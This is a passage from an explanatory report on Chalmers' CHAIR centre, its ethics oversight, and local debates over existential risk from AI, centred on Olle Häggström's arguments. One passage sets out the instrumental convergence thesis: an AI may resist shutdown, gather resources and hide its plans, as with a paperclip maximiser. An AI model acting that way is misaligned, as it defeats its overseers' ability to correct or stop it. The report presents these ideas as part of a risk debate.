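- organising courses on AI and ethics
- taking part in the assessment of CHAIR's internal project calls, and supporting decisions and collaboration in projects with outside partners
- connecting CHAIR with Swedish and international initiatives on AI ethics and the effects of AI on society

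Most of these duties involve teaching, advice and networking. Only the fourth gives the co-director a direct part in decisions about projects, and "participating" and "supporting" do not amount to a veto. This is still a more definite role in choosing projects than the committee is known to have had. It is unclear whether de Fine Licht sits on the Scientific Committee that judges the themes.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the same person may help researchers with the ethics of a proposal and then assess it. In a small centre this also has advantages, because the co-director can suggest changes early, when they are easy to make, and will know the project well when assessing it. But the review is much less independent than the one Eureka describes, and it relies heavily on one person who also teaches and does research.

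De Fine Licht has a doctorate in practical philosophy and is an associate professor in ethics and technology. According to Chalmers' *Karl de Fine Licht*, he researches social sustainability in cities and AI in public decision-making and higher education. His publications include studies of a decision-support system for the Swedish labour market and of large language models in universities. He has also written about antibiotic resistance, solar parks and "hostile architecture", the design of public places to keep some people away.

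One of his main subjects is how transparency affects legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a decision as rightful. He gave a CHAIR seminar on this, which AI Sweden's *Artificial intelligence in public decision-making* introduces with the examples of a bank loan and social security benefits. According to its title, the seminar was about how transparency can and cannot foster legitimacy. More recently he has turned to researchers' own use of AI. Karolinska Institutet's *Webinar on research ethics and AI* (2026) announced a talk by him in May on what counts as responsible research now that generative AI is common.

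De Fine Licht's published work is AI ethics in the usual sense, and none of the titles Chalmers lists for him mentions existential risk or alignment. He is therefore well placed to judge a system that ranks job seekers. The policy's clause about systems that spiral out of control matches his published work less closely than it matched Häggström's interests.

His research may still help with the policy's largest gap. A 2025 article of his proposes a framework based on procedural justice for resolving conflicts between values when public bodies use AI. Procedural justice concerns how fairly people reach a decision, such as whether they hear everyone affected and give reasons. CHAIR could use this approach without agreeing on how to weigh harm against benefit. For the hypothetical drone project, it could decide in advance who reviews the proposal, ask rescue workers and arms-control experts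 for their views, and publish its reasons.

CHAIR is not known to have changed or refused a project on ethical grounds, but it may have done so. Funders seldom publish their refusals, and outsiders are unlikely to hear about it if a researcher changes a plan after talking to the co-director.

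## Olle Häggström's ties to the centre and the dispute over AI risk

Olle Häggström's clearest tie to CHAIR is the ethics committee, which he chaired from early 2019 until at least 2021. He is a professor of mathematical statistics in the Department of Mathematical Sciences, and most of his academic work is in probability theory and statistical mechanics (the physics of systems with very many particles). No source found for this report shows him directing CHAIR or choosing its projects.

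It is unclear when his chairmanship ended or who else sat on the committee. He had probably left the post by July 2026, when Chalmers' web page on CHAIR's ethics work did not name him. It is also unclear whether he belongs to the CHAIR Faculty, though membership would mean little because researchers join by filling in a form.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, writes that his engagement in AI ethics has mostly been "teaching, committee work and so on", and that his heart and intellectual contributions are mostly in AI safety. This fits his tie to CHAIR, for which he did committee work. The views on existential risk that he developed in books, newspaper articles and two blogs are his own and not CHAIR's.

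### The AI Ethics seminars

In 2019 the committee started a public seminar series, "AI Ethics at Chalmers". Its first speaker, Karim Jebari of the Swedish Institute for Futures Studies, argued against a common scenario in which a machine built for a narrow task suddenly becomes a general agent, able to act in many different contexts. According to AI Sweden's *AI Ethics*, he reasoned that a machine can acquire new beliefs by learning, but can only derive new desires from those it already has or get them from outside, for example from a programmer. A chess program could thus learn everything about chess and still want only to win. General agents need general desires, which do not follow from narrow ones. If Jebari is right, general agents will not appear by accident, but developers can still build them on purpose.

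Announcements of seven talks give an idea of the series:

| Date | Speaker | Subject | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Karim Jebari | whether a narrow AI could become a general agent by itself | advanced AI |
| 2019 | Olle Häggström | a survey of AI ethics | probably both |
| December 2020 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, with Häggström | AI governance and AI risk | probably both |
| undated | Pontus Strimling, with Häggström | effects on society in the near term | present and near-term AI |
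| December 2023 | Olle Häggström | whether joining the race to advanced AI is defensible | advanced AI |
| March 2024 | Malin Rönnblom | what calls for "ethical AI" do in politics | present AI |
| December 2024 | Moa Johansson | who leads the Swedish debate on AI | the debate itself |

Häggström's survey started from CHAIR's new ethical policy, according to AI Sweden's *AI Ethics* notice for the third seminar. The label for the 2020 talk is a guess based on its title, *AI ethics online* (2020), and on an earlier article that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote about bridging near-term and long-term concerns. Strimling studies how AI will influence society over about 15 years, AI Sweden says. Rönnblom, a political scientist at Karlstad University, examined why discussions of AI so often end in a call for ethics and what the political consequences are, according to the abstract that Chalmers (2024) published.

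The list is incomplete, so the exact balance between present and advanced AI means little. But the seminars clearly covered advanced AI, which CHAIR's research themes have hardly done.

Chalmers still listed Häggström as a contact for the series in September 2025. Organising seminars is now one of the co-director's duties, but it is unclear whether CHAIR still runs this series or whether any talks took place in 2026. Häggström appeared at a public seminar on AI at Chalmers that September with Anders Ådahl, a member of parliament for the Centre Party, but Chalmers' *Politiken möter vetenskapen* (2026) lists the event under the Department of Mathematical Sciences and does not mention CHAIR.

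### An older dispute with computer scientists

The disagreement over AI risk in Gothenburg is older than CHAIR. In May 2016 Devdatt Dubhashi, a computer scientist at Chalmers, and Shalom Lappin of the University of Gothenburg gave a seminar on the dangers of AI and spent much of it attacking two books, Häggström's *Here Be Dragons* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Both books warn of machines that far surpass people in almost every kind of thinking.

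Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, object that much of the case for existential risk seems to rest on "mere logical possibility". They argue that faster chips do not imply equally fast progress in AI, because that progress comes in irregular spurts. Recent successes were in narrow tasks such as image recognition, mostly with large amounts of labelled data, and no system was improving itself in a loop. Copying the human brain did not look promising either, because scientists had essentially mapped all the nerve connections of a nematode worm by 2006 but had learned little from this about how its simple brain works.

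They concluded that the chance of superintelligence in the foreseeable future was "exceedingly small", and that researchers understood the danger too poorly to prepare for it, unlike the dangers of climate change or gene editing. They were far more worried about job losses, citing estimates that automation could eliminate up to half of all jobs in countries like the US and Sweden within a few decades. They still welcomed work on making existing kinds of machine learning safe and reliable.

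Häggström (2017) replied that Dubhashi and Lappin had put the whole burden of proof on their opponents. People may or may not be able to build a superintelligence by 2100 if technology keeps advancing, and he thought neither answer was obviously more plausible. Yet as he understood them, they assumed that people can't until somebody does. He compared this to assuming that all swans are white until somebody finds one that isn't. Someone with the opposite bias could just as well assume that superintelligence is coming until somebody proves that an obstacle makes it impossible. Häggström rejected both positions and called the habit "vulgopopperianism", after the philosopher Karl Popper, who stressed that a single observation can refute a general claim.

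The argument continued on Facebook. Someone asked whether even a small chance of superintelligence might deserve attention, given how much is at stake. Dubhashi answered that he and Lappin also ignored the non-zero chance of a black hole appearing at the CERN physics laboratory and destroying the world. Häggström's post reproduces a reply, presumably his own, that physicists had given strong arguments that a black hole disaster was unlikely and that nobody had done the same for AI.

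Häggström had the better argument about the burden of proof. AI's limitations in 2016 were weak evidence about what people could build by 2100, and some have since disappeared. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the research nonprofit METR found in November 2026 that AI was raising the rate of AI progress at Anthropic by about 70%. People still direct that work, but it is at least the beginning of the loop that Dubhashi and Lappin could not find in 2017. It is unclear whether either has changed their mind since.

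### Ethics and safety as allies

Many AI ethics researchers have a different objection, which does not depend on when superintelligence might arrive. They think talk of existential risk draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. Häggström replied to them in a 2024 essay. He concluded there, and in the published book chapter (Häggström 2026), that AI ethics and existential risk research compete less than people suppose and should unite against "accelerationists", who want AI companies to race ahead with little regulation.

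His first premise is that the total attention paid to AI's dangers is not fixed. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on the subject, 80 about ethics and 20 about safety. If safety coverage rises to 50 articles and the total stays the same, ethics coverage falls to 50. But if the safety news makes editors more interested in the whole subject and the total rises to 150, with 50 still about safety, ethics coverage rises to 100.

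Häggström cites two preliminary studies from 2023 that point towards the second outcome. Grunewald looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics, and the field seemed to gain substantially over the rest of the year after existential risk became big news that spring. But the release of GPT-4 had made all of AI more newsworthy at the same time, so this is weak evidence of cause and effect. Friedrich's experiment is better evidence, because people who first encountered AI safety concerns were more supportive of dealing with AI ethics problems. But it measured opinions, and funders with a fixed budget may behave differently. Häggström considers the question open, which is enough to show that critics are too sure of the harm.

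The second premise is that existential risk is real. It depends on three claims:

- people can build a machine vastly better than humans at the thinking needed to take over the world
- they can do so in the not-too-distant future
- unless they align its goals with human values, it may put other goals ahead of human welfare

To support the first claim, Häggström points out that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error and is very unlikely to have found the best possible brain. For the third, he relies on two ideas from the AI safety literature. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any goal gives an intelligent machine reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and hide its plans. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would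 resist being turned off, because it could not make any more once it was off.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström answers that they confuse facts with values, because a machine could know what people consider wrong and not care. He admits that nobody has strictly proved the claim about goals, but thinks it would be foolish to ignore.

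The last premise is that ethics and safety researchers both want caution, which gives them a common opponent. Émile Torres, a critic from the AI ethics side, argues instead that safety researchers and accelerationists have roots in the same futurist movements, so safety researchers will join the race as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Häggström concedes that there is some evidence for this, since the heads of the leading AI companies endorse safety and race forward anyway. But it does not fit his own position. In his May 2026 post *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, he writes that he would not simply let the companies proceed even if alignment were solved, and that he would still worry about democracy, the concentration of power and whether life would keep its meaning.

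The weakest step in the essay is the inference that groups with a common opponent should share a programme. A group that fights biased loan decisions might want banks to test their software and publish the results. A law could require this without slowing the most advanced AI, and a halt to new models would leave the banks' existing software in use. Häggström also offers guesses about why AI ethicists dismiss existential risk, suggesting for instance that some have joked about science fiction so often that they came to believe their own jokes. He labels these as speculation, but they could put off the ethicists he wants as allies.

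In July 2026, Häggström wrote in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* that he had become "less confident" that such an alliance was realistic. Both groups criticise the AI companies and want far-reaching regulation, but one thinks AI is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough, and the other because it is becoming too intelligent. He thinks critics who keep belittling what AI can do make it harder to warn the public, and so unintentionally help the companies.

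### From steering AI to stopping it

Häggström has also changed his mind about how to respond to AI risk. In his 2021 book *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking Machines"), he advised readers to try to influence the direction of AI development rather than halt it, because the incentives to continue were too strong. In *OpenAI and the Manhattan project* and other posts from March 2023, he called this advice misguided and argued for using regulation to buy time.

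Häggström writes on his newer blog that from about 2019 he gradually came to expect powerful AI sooner. In early 2023, after coming into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, he began to take seriously the possibility that it was only years away.

CHAIR gave Häggström opportunities to present these views. On 2 March 2023 he opened the centre's half-day seminar on AI and higher education with a lecture on AI before and after 2022. On 19 December that year he spoke in the AI Ethics series about the companies racing to build AI that many experts, including many of the companies' own managers and staff, consider an existential risk. According to the abstract (Chalmers, 2023), he would address whether taking part in this race is defensible, but the abstract does not give his answer.

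The usual defence of continuing to develop AI is that if a careful company stops, less careful ones will overtake it. Häggström reports that Anthropic gave this reason in June 2026 for not pausing on its own. The argument has some merit for a single company, but it is no reason to oppose a rule that binds all of them. Häggström therefore wants governments, and eventually international agreements, to stop the race between companies.

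He does not predict that AI will kill everyone. He thinks there is a real risk of it by the early 2030s or sooner, and Häggström describes three main ways in which humanity might escape:

- a technical obstacle stops progress before AI can overpower people
- alignment turns out to be much easier than expected
- people stop the race and keep it stopped until they know it is safe to go on

He finds all three plausible, but people can choose only the last. Anyone who opposes a halt is therefore relying on one of the other two, and he asks opponents to say how likely they think these are. Suppose someone gives a technical obstacle a 60% chance and, if none appears, gives easy alignment a 50% chance. That leaves a 20% chance that neither holds (0.4 × 0.5), which is a large risk to take with humanity's survival. Someone who is 99% sure of an obstacle could reasonably worry less. The framework clarifies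 what the two sides disagree about but does not settle who is right.

By November 2026 Häggström wanted the "emergency brakes" almost immediately. His main reasons were the METR report and a calculation by Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting. If AI doubles the speed of AI progress after about a year's worth of progress, the next year's worth takes six months. If each further year's worth doubles the speed again, the following ones take three months, six weeks and so on, and the whole series (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … months) adds up to one year. Cotra calls this naive because software can only become so efficient, but she expects that limit to be far away. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) accepts that nothing is certain and says that enormous changes may well come within months.

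### Two views in one research theme

Moa Johansson, a Chalmers computer scientist who was then co-director of CHAIR's host, the ICT Area of Advance, took a very different view in the same seminar series on 17 December 2024. The abstract in Chalmers' *AI Ethics* (2024) contrasts "immediate and real concerns" with "apocalyptic visions with no grounding in existing or soon-to-come technology". That dismissal is a stronger claim than saying present harms matter more, and it has become harder to defend now that AI does so much of the work of improving AI. It is unclear whether she still holds this view. By November 2026 she was a professor co-leading a project that uses AI to look for substances that break down PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants (Chalmers (2026)).

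Johansson also led CHAIR's theme on language models for mathematics and programming, together with the mathematician Johan Wästlund. In November 2026 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published about fifty researchers' answers to the question of how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparably serious and permanent loss of human control, before 2050. The Chalmers mathematicians Wästlund, Torbjörn Lundh and Häggström gave the three highest figures. Johansson and Wästlund have sharply different views of the danger, but their joint leadership of the theme suggests that this has not stopped them from cooperating.

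The newspaper asked the three why mathematicians were so worried, and Häggström (2026) published their answers in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra att*. His own explanation concerns computer scientists. Funding for AI collapsed twice, in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, after researchers had promised too much. He thinks this created a taboo, strongest in computer science departments, against discussing AI more advanced than what exists. He also thinks people who never discuss future AI easily come to assume that progress is about to stop. He calls his evidence anecdotal.

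Wästlund believes a mathematical way of thinking plays a part. As a teenager in the 1980s, Wästlund wrote a short program that played five-in-a-row. It gave each empty square a score without looking any moves ahead, but it surprised classmates, who thought the game required planning and a will to win. Wästlund concluded that people underestimate what simple calculations can do until they have seen it. For example, mathematicians proved long ago that a machine can build a copy of itself, although nobody has yet seen a robot gather its own materials and do so.

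Neither explanation shows that the mathematicians are right. Three people from one university are a tiny sample, and Wästlund acknowledges that the colleagues may have influenced each other. According to Häggström, the answers from all fifty researchers varied widely. The credible risk estimate that Dubhashi and Lappin asked for in 2017 therefore still does not exist.

Häggström and Moa Johansson seem to agree that Swedish politicians have said little about AI. In her 2024 talk, Johansson presented a pilot study she had done with five colleagues on opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers since the early 2010s. Their preliminary finding was that academics were leading the debate and politicians were relatively silent. At the seminar in September 2026, Häggström and Ådahl discussed why AI had come up so little in that year's election campaign.
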